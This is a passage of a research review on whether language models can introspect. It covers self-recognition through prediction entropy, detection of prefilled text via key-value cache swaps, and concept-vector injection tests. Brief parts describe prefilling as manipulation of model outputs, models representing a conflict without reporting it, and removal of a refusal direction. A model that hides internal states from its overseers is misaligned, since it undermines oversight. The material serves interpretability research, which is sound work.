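The ordinary prefill trials differ from the choice blindness experiments in that Lindsey's inserted words were mostly absurd in context, while both faces in a pair were reasonable choices. A participant handed a photograph of a teapot would surely object, even without remembering the chosen face. To make the tests comparable, an experimenter would have to insert a word that suits the sentence but that the model had been unlikely to choose, such as "bread" in place of "warmth" after the sentence about the oven. An injection could then either strengthen the stored "warmth" or replace it with "bread".

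## Surprise, stored plans and the detection of inserted text

Lindsey's planted word may have changed what Claude had been about to say, or only what seemed to fit the sentence. G. and Lindsey studied this problem in open models, where they could measure predictions at every token and edit the key-value cache. *From Simulation to Enaction* looks for implicit recognition, which appears in a model's predictions when it reads its own text without being asked who wrote it, and explicit recognition, which is the model's answer when asked.

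### Lower entropy on a model's own text

G. and Lindsey measure implicit recognition by the entropy of the next-token probabilities,

H = −Σ p(w) ln p(w), with w running over the vocabulary.

If the four words from the textbook example were the only possible continuations of "So long and thanks for", H would be about 1.21 nats. If the model instead gave "all" a probability of 0.97 and each of the other three 0.01, H would be about 0.17.

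Post-trained models predicted on-policy text with three to four times lower entropy than off-policy text. Authorship is not the only cause, since the drop occurs mainly in the assistant's turn and is largest when the model plays its default character, the Assistant, rather than another character from the developer's instructions.

To compare authors, G. and Lindsey used 20 simple questions, such as "What causes earthquakes?", and had five models read one another's answers as well as their own. Some models write plainer prose, which every reader finds easier to predict, and some are more confident readers. A five-by-five grid of readers and writers makes it possible to allow for both. Writing H(A, B) for model A's entropy when it reads model B's answers, one can compute

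½ [H(A, B) + H(B, A) − H(A, A) − H(B, B)].

Differences in plainness and confidence cancel out, so a positive result means the two models predict more confidently on their own answers than on each other's. G. and Lindsey found lower entropy on a model's own text. The difference grew with model size, from almost zero at 2 billion parameters to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats at 70 billion. A drop of 0.4 nats is equivalent to choosing among a third fewer equally likely words.

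The measure tracks only how well a text fits the model's usual output, whoever wrote it, so this kind of recognition doesn't require the model to represent the text as its own.

The signal also weakens as a model adapts to foreign text. In an experiment from *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026), Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answered as a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant when asked about looking at the stars. The same model then read these answers under an instruction to be a helpful assistant. Their average surprise over the first 20 tokens was two to three times as high as under the original persona instructions, but the ratio was smaller by token 80. A long insertion in an unfamiliar voice would therefore stand out most near its beginning.

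### How one surprising word affects the next prediction

A model becomes more confident when it reads its own text, and G. and Lindsey trace part of this effect to surprise, S = −ln p(w), which Cetoli called surprisal. The average surprise of the next token equals the entropy when the model samples the text from its own probabilities, and is usually higher when the text comes from another source.

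They measured what a single word does. Starting from a fixed context in which the model's next-token probabilities had entropy H, they appended one word and recorded the new entropy H′. They repeated this with words from twenty ranks of the distribution. In one context the most probable next word was "were", and less probable ones included "lived" and "built". The results followed a roughly straight line:

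ΔH/H ≈ a (S − H)/H + β.

Here ΔH is H′ − H, so the left side is the relative change in entropy. The fraction on the right, the relative excess surprise, measures how much more surprising the word was than the model's predictions implied on average. The factor a measures how strongly the entropy change depends on that excess, and β is the change when the word is exactly as surprising as expected.

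In the textbook example, "that" has a surprise of 2.53 and a relative excess of (2.53 − 1.21)/1.21, or about 1.08. "All" has a surprise of 0.82 and a relative excess of about −0.32. With invented values of a = 0.3 and β = 0, reading "that" would raise the entropy by 32%, and reading "all" would lower it by 10%. With β = −0.4, even reading "that" would lower it by about 8%.

G. and Lindsey fitted the line in three conditions. In one, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was about to start its reply to each of the 20 questions. In the other two, the same model and its base version (the network before post-training) each read 50 passages of web text without chat markers. The sensitivity a was similar in all three conditions. The intercept β was close to zero for both models on web text but strongly negative in the chat, where entropy fell even after an ordinarily surprising word.

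The base model thus already tends to become less certain after an odd word, and post-training adds a general fall in entropy in the assistant's turn. But the chat measurements all come from the first word of a reply, which is hard to predict under any instruction when the question is new, as G. observed in the detective and pirate experiment. Entropy may fall after it for that reason alone. Running the base model on the same 20 openings would show how much of the negative β comes from post-training.

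To test whether surprise itself causes the change, G. and Lindsey sorted activations by how surprising the incoming token was and averaged them within each group. The averages form a curve through activation space from low surprise to high. Pushing the activations in layers 0 to 39 towards the high end raised the entropy of the next prediction, and pushing them towards the low end reduced it.

The same procedure also gave a curve for the model's uncertainty, meaning the entropy of the prediction it was about to make. Pushing activations along that curve over a range of 0.93 nats changed the output entropy by only 0.04 nats in chats and 0.06 nats on web text. A researcher could therefore read the model's uncertainty from these activations, even though the model's prediction hardly depends on the uncertainty encoded there.

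The surprise representation is relevant to access because the network can't compute it from the incoming token alone. The network also needs the prediction from the previous token, which it could look up or recompute. The steering experiment intervenes after the surprise signal has been computed, so it shows what the signal does but not how the network obtains it. An experimenter could test whether the network looks up the prediction by changing the one stored at the previous token, keeping both tokens the same, and checking whether the surprise signal changes.

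### Settling on a topic before the first word

Surprise at single tokens may not explain how a model recognises a departure from what it was going to write about. To study this, G. and Lindsey used eight pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair leaves the topic open, as in "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting," and the other specifies one, as in "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting." The other seven pairs concern a sport, a chemical element, an art form, a technology, a historical figure, a philosopher and an invention.

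They sampled 50 replies to each open prompt from both versions of Llama. In all eight domains the post-trained model chose its favourite topic more often than the base model did, and it named fewer different topics. The post-trained model's choice is therefore largely predictable before it writes anything.

Counting replies doesn't show where in the network this preference resides, or when it forms. Gurnee and colleagues examined activations with a method they call the Jacobian lens. For each token in the vocabulary, it finds the direction in the activations that, averaged over many texts, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. In seven prompts, they asked a post-trained Claude model and its base version to choose an item from some category but not reveal it yet. The word the post-trained model eventually gave already ranked at or near the top of the lens output while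 the model was processing the user's message, which was typically not the case in the base model.

The word "plan" can also suggest a private choice that the text does not determine. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) gave two open models ten numbered options, told them to choose one secretly and had them reply only "DONE". Every run has the same transcript up to that point, and therefore the same activations, so no run can contain a private choice that another lacks. When asked later, the models gave answers spread across the ten options. They could retain a choice only once something in the text had fixed it. When the context stated that the secret choice was number 8, they put about 99.9% of their probability on it.

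*Failure of Latent State Persistence* tests are another way to look for such a choice.

In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025), the user tells a model to think of a whole number between 1 and n and then asks, in separate trials, whether it is 1, whether it is 2, and so on. If the model holds one number and answers honestly, its probabilities of answering "Yes" must add up to 1. A different total is evidence against a fixed number, but a total of 1 would not prove that the model holds a number, since a model that answered "Yes" with a probability of 1/n every time would also produce that total.

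A stored plan can therefore only be a tendency that the prompt determines. Suppose, for illustration, that the prompt about food leads to sushi in 90% of replies and pizza in 10%. The cache at the user's tokens is identical in every case and favours sushi. Comparing a pizza reply with this tendency would give the model some evidence that it had not written the reply, even though it had.

### Openings that depart from the plan

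G. and Lindsey next checked whether an off-plan opening disturbs the model's predictions. They began a reply with the first few tokens of the model's own answer to the specific prompt, such as "Haggis is". This opening is on-policy after "Describe haggis" but off-policy after "Think of a food", because the model would usually have chosen something else.

The post-trained model's entropy over tokens 6 to 300 was higher after the open prompt in all eight domains. The base model's entropy was lower after the open prompt. One sentence in the paper reports the opposite result for the post-trained model, but the plotted results and the abstract both indicate that off-plan openings raise its entropy.

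G. and Lindsey interpret the rise in entropy as a conflict with a cached intention. But the two conditions also use different prompts, and a prompt that names haggis gives the model more information about the rest of the answer than one that only mentions food. The base model showed the opposite result, which makes the prompt difference a less likely explanation, though the two models may use the prompt differently. A closer comparison would keep the open prompt and vary the opening, using the model's favourite food in one condition and an unusual one in the other. Even then, entropy could rise because the word "haggis" is surprising, without the model later comparing it with a plan.

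### Swapping the cache behind a finished answer

The experiment on explicit recognition uses the same prompts with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The system prompt tells the model that there is a 50% chance that researchers wrote the beginning of its response. The model has to answer the question, check its answer for signs of inserted text, and end with a verdict of "PREFILLED" or "NOT PREFILLED". The instructions suggest signs such as an abrupt change of style or an opening that doesn't sound like the model's own voice.

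G. and Lindsey then replaced the keys and values at the user's tokens with those from the other prompt in the pair. They had matched the prompts' token counts, so each entry had a counterpart. The replacement could start as late as when the model began to analyse its answer. In that case the model had written or read the whole answer with the original cache, and the activations at the answer's tokens did not change. Only the tokens of the analysis and the verdict used the new entries.

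They made the swap in two directions. In the first, the model answered the open prompt freely and, without a swap, correctly reported no prefill. After they swapped in the entries from the prompt about haggis, it reported that its answer had been prefilled. They induced such false alarms in all eight domains, though not with the same timing in each. Starting the swap at the first generated token worked in five of the eight. Counting a domain as a success if any timing works makes a chance success more likely, so the result of eight out of eight is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks.

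To test the opposite direction, they put an opening about haggis after the open prompt, and the model correctly reported the opening as prefilled. They used the five domains where the model reliably detected openings of 4 to 15 tokens: food, sport, element, art form and technology. Without the swap, the probability of "PREFILLED" at the verdict was between 0.56 and 0.99. With the entries from the matching specific prompt, it fell below 0.01 in four domains and to 0.16 for the element.

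Damage to the cache cannot easily explain both results. A damaged cache might make any answer look suspicious, but the swap raised suspicion when it created a mismatch and removed suspicion when it created a match. The late swap also shows that the model had not reached its verdict while the answer was being written. If it had stored a conclusion at the answer's tokens and repeated it later, changing the user's tokens afterwards would have had little effect. G. and Lindsey conclude that the model makes the comparison when the comparison is needed.

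The swap reversed the verdict without changing any word of the answer, so in these cases the decisive factor was how the answer related to the user's tokens. The model's written analysis gives a different explanation. In one transcript without any swap, the model described a colour as a deep, rich blue and then suspected a prefill because the first sentence was "a bit more poetic than my usual tone". Style may well contribute to such verdicts too.

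### Whether surprise carries the verdict

A mismatch between "haggis" and the expected topic might influence the verdict as something like a feeling of surprise, through the same representation that affects entropy.

 That is, the network might register only that something was unlikely, without comparing topics. G. and Lindsey tested this by splitting the effect of the swap in two. At each layer they computed the result of attention once with the original entries and once with the swapped ones, and took the difference:

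Δo = o(swapped) − o(original) = P Δo + (1 − P) Δo.

P projects a vector onto the subspace spanned by all their representations of entropy and surprise, so the first term is the part of the change inside that subspace and the second is the rest. Adding only the first term gave the same verdict as no swap, while adding only the second reproduced the swap's whole effect.

The information that changes the verdict therefore comes from outside the surprise subspace. G. and Lindsey also conclude that the comparison does not pass through these representations at all, but the test does not quite establish this. It filters what attention brings in from the user's tokens, but a later layer could itself compare the topics and write the result into the surprise subspace. Ruling this out would require holding the surprise signal at its original value throughout the analysis and checking whether the swap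 still reversed the verdict.

G. also found that a related signal can strongly affect explicit judgements in the same model. The model read a one-sentence summary and answered "Me" or "Someone else" to indicate who wrote it. Without intervention, the average probability of "Me" was 0.85 for 20 summaries the model had written and 0.16 for 20 written by people. G. then steered layers 0 to 28 along a direction that tracks the entropy of upcoming predictions. Strong steering towards low entropy raised the probability to about 0.99 for both sets, and strong steering towards high entropy lowered it to about 0.05 for both.

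At either extreme of steering, the model no longer distinguished its own summaries from human ones. Steering changed how readily it classified a text as its own, which is compatible with the model using other evidence to tell texts apart. The effect of steering different tokens supports this reading. Steering only the tokens before the summary raised the probability of "Me" for human texts from 0.16 to 0.71. Steering only the summary never made the model classify human texts as its own, and in either direction it made the model misclassify its own summaries. About 90% of the effect came from a component that tracks average entropy over the preceding context.

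Low entropy is not enough for the model to claim authorship either. It has very low entropy on famous passages, such as the Declaration of Independence, but correctly denies having written them. G. concludes that self-recognition draws on several signals. The two results also concern different tasks. A summary presented on its own has no earlier plan behind it in the conversation, whereas the model can answer the prefill question by comparing a reply with the user's request. Entropy could therefore matter for recognizing summaries, while topic matters for detecting prefills.

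A model can also react internally to inserted text without showing that reaction in its reply. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as improving animal welfare and keeping food cheap, and then prefilled the option it had not preferred. Immediately afterwards, the word "BUT" appeared strongly in the Jacobian lens, much more so than in the base model or after a prefill of the preferred option. Claude still argued for the inserted choice in 88% of cases. This fits well with Wang and colleagues' finding that resistance and detection hardly correlate, since a network can represent a conflict without acting on it or reporting it in its reply.

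### A stored plan or a changed question

G. and Lindsey describe the swapped entries as the model's intent. On their account, the user's tokens hold a plan to write about, say, sushi, and the swap replaces it with a plan to write about haggis. The model then compares its answer with the wrong plan.

But the entries come from a prompt that names haggis. Later tokens get information about the user's message only through its keys and values, which G. and Lindsey replaced with those of a different message. For the tokens that produce the verdict, the user has in effect asked for a description of haggis, so an answer about sushi no longer fits the question, but one that begins "Haggis is" does. An outside reader given the altered question and the same answer would reach the same verdicts without knowing anything about what the model had planned.

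This alternative explains both directions of the swap and why late swaps work. It also explains the result about surprise, because the name of the requested topic would lie outside the surprise subspace, just as a plan would. The experiment still shows that the verdict depends on activations at the user's tokens, but not whether the relevant content is a plan or the model's reading of the request.

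G. and Lindsey say only that the result is "consistent with" intent being stored at the user's tokens. In their discussion, they mention that a model may also recognise its own style or the dispositions of its default character, but they do not raise the possibility that the swap changes the question.

Their other results make a stored plan plausible. The post-trained model's choice of topic can be predicted from the open prompt, and Gurnee and colleagues could read an unstated choice at the user's tokens. But when a user names haggis, the requested topic and the planned topic are the same, so entries from that prompt cannot distinguish them.

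The ideal control would swap entries between two runs of the same open prompt in which the model had planned different foods. No such pair exists, because identical prompts produce identical entries.

A workable substitute would use two open prompts that mean the same but usually lead to different answers. Suppose "Think of a food" usually leads to sushi and "Pick something to eat" usually leads to pizza. Either food is a good answer to either prompt, so an outside reader would have no reason to object after a swap. If the model wrote about sushi and then reported a prefill after the experimenter swapped in the entries from the second prompt, its report would depend on the prompt's leaning towards a particular food, not on what the prompt requested. The two prompts would need to be equal in length and produce strong, reliably different preferences.

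A more direct control would edit the choice inside one prompt, and Gurnee and colleagues have a tool for this. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, and the Jacobian lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When they swapped the activations' components along the directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby" and left everything else unchanged, the model named rugby. Across many categories, such swaps put the substitute among the five most likely answers 88% of the time.

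They made the exchange before the model answered. To test the stored-plan account, an experimenter would first let the model write about soccer, then make the exchange only in the activations behind the cached entries at the user's tokens, and ask the model whether it wrote the text. If the model reported a prefill, that would support the account. The experimenter should also ask whether the user had named a sport, because the direction for "Rugby" might make the model misread the request. If the model correctly answered no but still denied writing the text about soccer, the changed-question account would be hard to defend.

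Even then, the model might recalculate its preference from the request when it gives the verdict. The experimenter could test for this by restricting the edit to the layers where the preferred sport first appears, leaving the wording of the request intact in the layers below. A model that recalculated its choice from those lower layers should then confirm its answer.

### Whether training gives a model a reason to look

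What training rewards affects how plausible it is that a model consults a stored plan to learn about itself. Shiller argues that no stage of training does much to encourage a model to examine its own states.

In pretraining, the network predicts what people wrote, so a good model of people helps more than a good model of itself. When developers then train it on human preferences, it has to learn which answers people like. Knowing how certain it is might help it avoid false statements, but Shiller thinks this needs nothing as elaborate as introspection. Training on mathematics or programming, where a program can check the answer, comes closest to rewarding introspection, because the model works through its own attempts and might do better if it noticed a mistake. Shiller replies that it could notice the mistake by rereading the attempt, just as it can criticise a user's. An ability that helped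 only in a few tasks would also be unlikely to develop from scratch at that stage.

Shiller adds that a model able to report one kind of state may not be able to report others. Training might produce an attention head that retrieves one useful quantity without producing a general ability to inspect activations. Even a model with that general ability might not use it when writing as the assistant, because most of the first-person text it learned from refers to someone else.

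G. and Lindsey agree about pretraining but think post-training can make it useful for a model to recognise its own output. They don't demonstrate the benefit, but it might be that a model that has chosen a topic can continue with confidence when it recognises the text so far as its own. If somebody else wrote the opening, the model does better to infer what that writer intended.

G. and Lindsey's measurements at different training stages fit this account less well than one might expect. In OLMo-3, an open model with published versions from successive stages of training, they found signs of implicit recognition already after supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers. Their results also suggest that direct preference optimisation (DPO), a stage that raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one, may extend recognition beyond the assistant's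 turn. Both methods use answers collected beforehand, and neither rewards the model for what it does with text it has just sampled. G. and Lindsey call it surprising that these methods are enough to produce recognition.

They suggest that the low entropy on a model's own text is a side effect of training. Training makes the model more confident in the assistant's turn, so the text it samples there contains fewer surprising tokens. The base model is already more confident after unsurprising text, so sampling such text makes the trained model more confident still. This explanation requires no reward for self-recognition. If it is right, the low entropy is weak evidence about whether training encourages a model to consult its earlier states.

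*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) finds that another ability, noticing an injected concept, emerges at a different point in training. The researchers tested OLMo-3.1-32B after each training stage and subtracted the rate of false alarms from the rate of correct detections. The difference was −11.5 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning and +9.8 after DPO. In further training runs that started from the fine-tuned model, DPO gave +14.4 points, while training the model to imitate only the preferred answers gave −13.5. The ability seems to depend on the contrast between a better and a worse answer. No single subject area in the training data was necessary.

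Part of this improvement may come from the model learning when not to report an injection. The base and fine-tuned models often claimed to detect an injection when there was none, and these false alarms nearly disappeared after DPO. The researchers also found features in another model, Gemma-3-27B, that produce "No" by default until signs of an injection suppress them. A model could already have such signs before DPO and learn only during DPO to stop claiming a detection when they are absent.

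Both sides can cite these results. The ability to notice altered activations appeared even though preference pairs about ordinary requests don't reward it, so the lack of an incentive is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. But the abilities to recognize one's own text and to detect injected concepts emerge at different stages, as one would expect if Shiller is right that such abilities are separate and narrow.

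Training may also reward storing a plan without rewarding reports about it. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a post-trained model no longer needs to predict the user's next word, so it can use its computation at the user's tokens to prepare the reply. When a user mentioned having taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, words such as "unsafe" and "dangerous" ranked high in the lens before the message ended. In the base model, the top words at that point were about pain. Preparing early helps the model answer, but that doesn't by itself explain why a model would compare its finished answer with the preparation or tell a user the result.

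G. and Lindsey leave open whether reinforcement learning on a model's own samples would produce a different form of recognition. An experiment could train two copies of a model on the same answers and rewards, with one copy writing all the answers. If being the author matters, that copy should become better at recognising its own text. If the other copy did equally well, exposure to the answers would be enough, and the case for a special incentive would be much weaker.

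## Changing earlier activations while the text stays the same

Whether or not training encourages a model to consult its earlier states, an experimenter can test whether they affect what it later says. The experimenter runs the same conversation twice, token for token, and adds a concept vector to the activations in only one of the runs. The text normally fixes the activations, so without the intervention the two runs would be the same. A person who has only the transcript must give the same verdict on both. If the model's verdicts differ, so that

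D = P("yes" | text, injection) − P("yes" | text, no injection)

is clearly above zero, the difference must have reached the answer through the activations.

This reasoning holds only while the two transcripts match. They can diverge from the first token of the reply, and the model may then be reading its own words again. A positive D also doesn't show how the activations changed the answer. The vector might set off an internal check for unusual activity, or it might just push the network towards the word "yes". Such a push is harder to rule out if the experimenter is still adding the vector while the model answers.

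### A vector that stays on during the answer

In the injected-thoughts test, which produced the reply about amphitheaters, Lindsey tells the model that half of the trials will contain an injected thought. He starts adding the vector at the line break just before he asks whether the model detects an injected thought, and he keeps adding it until the reply is finished.

Claude Opus 4.1's success rate of about 20% is too high to be explained by random claims of detection. Lindsey saw no false positives from the production Claude models in 100 trials without an injection, which is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%.

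Lindsey tested several simpler explanations. One was that the vectors made the model say "yes" to anything, but they did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer is no. Another was that the vector pushed the model to talk about the concept, and claiming to detect it was the easiest way to do so. To test this, Lindsey used a version of the prompt that let the model talk about any concept it chose if it detected nothing. It still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials.

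The model needed to be told what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, the injection raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but just two of 50 replies suggested awareness of the concept. Random vectors also produced detections in nine of 100 trials, though they had to be much stronger than the concept vectors. A random vector has no known meaning that the model could report, so in these trials the model seems to have detected a disturbance.

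If a model reports noticing a concept before it has written the concept's name, it cannot have based that report on reading the name. Naming the concept correctly is weaker evidence that the model accessed its internal states. The vector for "bread" makes the word "bread" more likely wherever it is active, so a model that has already said "yes" may name the right concept for that reason.

### A vector on an earlier sentence only

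In his test of thoughts versus text, Lindsey limits the injection to the tokens of an earlier sentence, as in the planted-word experiment. He then asks the model either to say what word it thinks about when it reads the sentence or to repeat the sentence exactly.

He used 50 pairs of sentences and words. To score the first question, a second model chose which of ten words, including the injected one, was closest to the answer, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time. The second question required an exact copy. Every Claude model did well above chance at its best layer and strength, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best.

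The vector was no longer active when the model answered, so it must have affected the answer through the sentence's keys and values. But the question asks for a word that comes to mind, and a sentence whose activations have been shifted towards bread can make the model answer "bread" even if it doesn't detect the change. Lindsey calls the result "not particularly surprising", since earlier research had found such abstract representations in the middle and late layers. He also says the Opus models did much worse without the instruction to answer immediately.

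Neither test shows whether a model can detect an intervention that ended before it answers. In one, the model is asked to detect the intervention while the vector is still active, and in the other, the vector is removed before the model answers, but the model is not asked about the intervention.

### Removing the vector before asking about it

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues filled this gap in *Latent Introspection*, which they revised in November 2026. They mainly studied Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers. The experiment has four steps:

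1. The researchers write a first user message and a first assistant reply. The message explains that a concept may have been injected.
2. They add a concept vector in layers 21 to 42 while the network computes the keys and values for this first exchange.
3. They remove the vector and process a second user message, which asks, "Do you detect an injected thought in your previous message?"
4. They start the reply with "The answer is" and record the probability that the next token is "yes".

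The model writes nothing while the vector is active, so it has no steered output to read. The vector cannot act directly on the answer, because the researchers remove it before the model answers. The first message states that a concept has been injected into the model, but this cannot help the model tell the two conditions apart because the statement appears in both.

With only a short explanation of the procedure, the injection raised the average probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. The researchers then added to the first message a document containing Janus's argument about how information flows through a transformer and the abstract of Lindsey's paper. This raised the probability of "yes" from 0.3% to 39.9% with an injection, but only from 0.2% to 0.8% without one, when "yes" would be a false positive. These are averages over nine concepts and ten versions of each vector.

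To test whether the document helped just by lengthening the message, and with it the stretch of altered activations, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tried other documents of about the same length, including meaningless filler, a cheerful text on gardening and a history of introspection in psychology. Balanced accuracy reached at most 57% with these, compared with 70% for the document on transformers.

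The advantage disappeared when the researchers instead asked whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" at the moment, without describing any mechanism. Balanced accuracy was then 68% with no document and 84% with the filler. This question is easier to answer without detecting an intervention, because an injected concept probably is salient. In another version, the researchers falsely told the model that they had retrained its weights. With the document on transformers, accuracy reached 84%, higher than with the true description. The model's "yes" therefore doesn't show that it could tell what had been done to it.

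### Control questions

An injection might also make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. For 24 questions with an obvious answer, such as whether people can breathe underwater without equipment, the injection changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points. It had more effect on questions where the model's answer was uncertain. The shift was up to 8.0 points on matters of opinion or definition, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and up to 25.8 points on four questions that invite a common mistake, such as whether snakes have eyelids. In several conditions, the probability of "yes" shifted more on these four questions than on the question about injection.

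The researchers also replaced the concept vectors with random vectors of the same size. Across 16 combinations of wording and document, the random vectors raised the probability of "yes" by an average of 0.24 percentage points, compared with 21.1 for the concept vectors. The vector's size alone therefore does not explain the increase, and its direction matters.

### Recovering the concept

To test whether the model retained the injected concept, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave it a numbered list of the nine concepts and asked for the number of the injected one. They shuffled the list between trials, so a lingering tendency to say "love" would not by itself produce the number next to "love".

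They measured the result as mutual information, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about the injected concept after seeing the model's answer:

I = H(answer) − H(answer | concept).

H is entropy, here in bits. With nine equally common concepts, perfect answers would give log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, and answers unrelated to the concept would give 0. The model reached 0.61 bits without a document and 1.05 bits with the one on transformers. The latter is equivalent to narrowing nine equally likely concepts down to about four. The best of the 24 combinations reached 1.66 bits, equivalent to narrowing them down to about three.

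Accuracy varied widely between concepts. With the document on transformers, the model chose "programming" in 99.7% of the trials where that was the correct answer, but it also chose it in 43% of all trials. It chose "love" in 39% of the trials where the researchers had injected that concept, eight times its rate across all trials. It almost never chose "bread", even when they had injected it.

These figures come from layer 62, not from the model's output. The researchers obtained them with the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's vector into token probabilities as if it came from the last layer. The information about concepts was also greatest under a poetic wording with which the model detected injections no better than chance. So a network can carry information about which concept was injected even when its output doesn't reliably indicate whether there was an injection.

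### A signal that weakens in the final layers

The logit lens also shows that the probability of "yes" only starts to differ between the two conditions at about layer 48, although the vectors act in layers 21 to 42. After an injection, this probability comes close to 100% around layer 60, then drops sharply in the last two or three layers. Two larger models showed a similar drop.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that post-training may have taught the model to deny having unusual abilities, that claims of such abilities may be rare in its training text, or that it may default to "no" when a question is unfamiliar. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar and colleagues, offers some support for the post-training explanation. When they removed a direction linked to refusals from Gemma-3-27B, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from 0% to 7.3%.

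The finding means that researchers who look only at a model's replies can miss an effect of earlier activations. It does not show that the model knows about the injection and conceals it, because the logit lens applies the final conversion to a vector that the network has not finished computing. A high value for "yes" at layer 60 may be one of several signals that the last layers combine.

### Detecting something and guessing what it is

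In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald argue that models detect an anomaly without identifying it. They ran a larger version of Lindsey's injected-thoughts test on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of its usable replies and Llama in 4.3% to 31.7%. Neither model named the right concept in more than 14%, and neither had any false positives in a few dozen control trials.

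The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept. Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. If the models had partial access to the content, one would expect near misses, such as "boats" for "oceans".

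Lederman and Mahowald also switched off the vector at the end of the user's message. Qwen detected the injection about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the vector had been added in the middle or late layers. In another experiment, with the vector left on, wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the reply and correct ones after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. We would expect this order if the model first settles on a default guess and the vector sometimes has time to push it towards the right word. Macar and colleagues likewise found that detection and identification rely on largely different parts of Gemma-3-27B.

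The result about shuffled lists seems to contradict this account, since a model without information about the content could not pick the right number more often than chance. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the vector's effects may persist in the cache without the model recognising them as an injection. On this view, "love" remains slightly more prominent than the other options on the list, and the model picks the most prominent one. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit on their result and claim that the content of an earlier injection can influence a later answer, not that the model uses that content to detect the injection.

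### Uncertainty in place of detection

*Introspection or entropy?* (Sridharan, 2026), a LessWrong post, proposes an alternative explanation that doesn't require a detector, in which an injection makes a model less sure of every answer. The model would then answer "yes" more often when asked about an injection, as it would to other questions it normally answers with a firm "no".

Sridharan measures answers by their log-odds,

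L = ln [P("yes") / P("no")],

because probabilities can hide large changes. Suppose an injection raises L by 4 for two questions. If one starts at −10, the probability of "yes" rises from 0.005% to 0.25%, which looks like no change. If the other starts at −2, it rises from 12% to 88%. A control question with a very obvious answer can therefore seem unaffected although the injection moved it just as far.

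Sridharan tested 14 open models from five families with 50 concepts, either asking whether they had detected an injected thought or asking a factual question such as "Is the Earth flat?" On average, the injection raised the log-odds for both kinds of question by about the same amount (a difference of 0.013, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.16). In individual models, the difference ranged from 4.14 in favour of the question about injection to 2.83 in favour of the factual ones. The starting log-odds were the best predictor of the shift. The further they were from zero, in either direction, the more the injection tended to move them back towards it.

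A second test asked the models whether they had detected a thought about a named concept, such as oceans. They were as likely to say yes when the vector stood for something remote, such as masquerades, as when it stood for oceans. None of the 14 models showed a statistically significant difference, which fits well with Lederman and Mahowald's account. A third test reversed the question and asked whether this was a control trial. Some models moved towards "no", as expected if they were either detecting the vector or becoming less certain. Others moved towards "yes", and Sridharan could not fully explain why.

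In a reply to the post, a *Latent Introspection* researcher pointed out that Sridharan had left the vector on while the models answered. This adds noise to the answer and makes the injected word more likely. Removing the vector before the models answer avoids both effects.

Two published results also count against the idea that an injection only pulls the log-odds towards zero. Such a pull should move a firm "no" more than a less firm one. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' main test, the model's "no" was slightly firmer without the document (0.2% "yes") than with it (0.8%), yet the injection multiplied the odds of "yes" by about 1.5 without the document and by about 80 with it. Such a pull also cannot raise the probability of "yes" above 50%. Qwen2.5-72B reached a balanced accuracy of 88.6% with the document, which requires an average probability of "yes" of at least 77% after an injection.

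Growing uncertainty therefore cannot explain all of these results, though it may explain part of them. It would account for the large shifts on questions that invite mistakes. It also weakens the evidence from questions with obvious answers, where even a hundredfold increase, from 0.001% to 0.1%, would count as a change of less than 0.2 points.

### Altered activations and altered text

Singh and colleagues accept that a model needs more than the text to tell whether an injection occurred, but they question whether its answer means that its activations were altered. In Lindsey's test, something is unusual in every trial with altered activations, so a model that detects only unusualness would do just as well.

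The researchers therefore added trials in which they left the activations alone and put an instruction before the usual prompt, such as "You are obsessed with X", where X was a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern when they could choose only between an injection and no intervention. But both models also often reported an injection when only the text had changed. With "altered text" as a third option, Llama performed at about chance and tended to report an injection, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two options but failed with three.

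This is strong evidence against taking "I detect an injected thought" literally, but weaker evidence about whether the models have access to their activations. An instruction to be obsessed with a concept also changes the activations, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that a model may detect the change without correctly identifying its source. They have not tested whether the signal they found distinguishes injection from instruction.

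The altered text was also visible, so a person reading the transcript would see the instruction and choose "altered text" without knowing anything about activations. The models' failure on these trials is therefore partly a failure to use text they could read, which makes it harder to draw conclusions about what they can detect internally.

### Bypassing the state that a report describes

Morris and Plunkett raised a more general objection in 2025, which they call causal bypassing. An intervention may change an internal state and also cause a correct report about it, without the state helping to cause the report. An injection of "bread" might make bread prominent in the network and, by a separate route, push the model to answer "yes". The answer would be true and would depend on the injection, but not on the prominence of bread.

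Morris and Plunkett think most other tests cannot rule this out, and they consider Lindsey's design the best available protection against it. There is no obvious reason why a vector for bread should make a model more likely to claim that somebody has injected a thought. This could still happen by accident if some concept vectors point partly in a direction that favours answering "yes".

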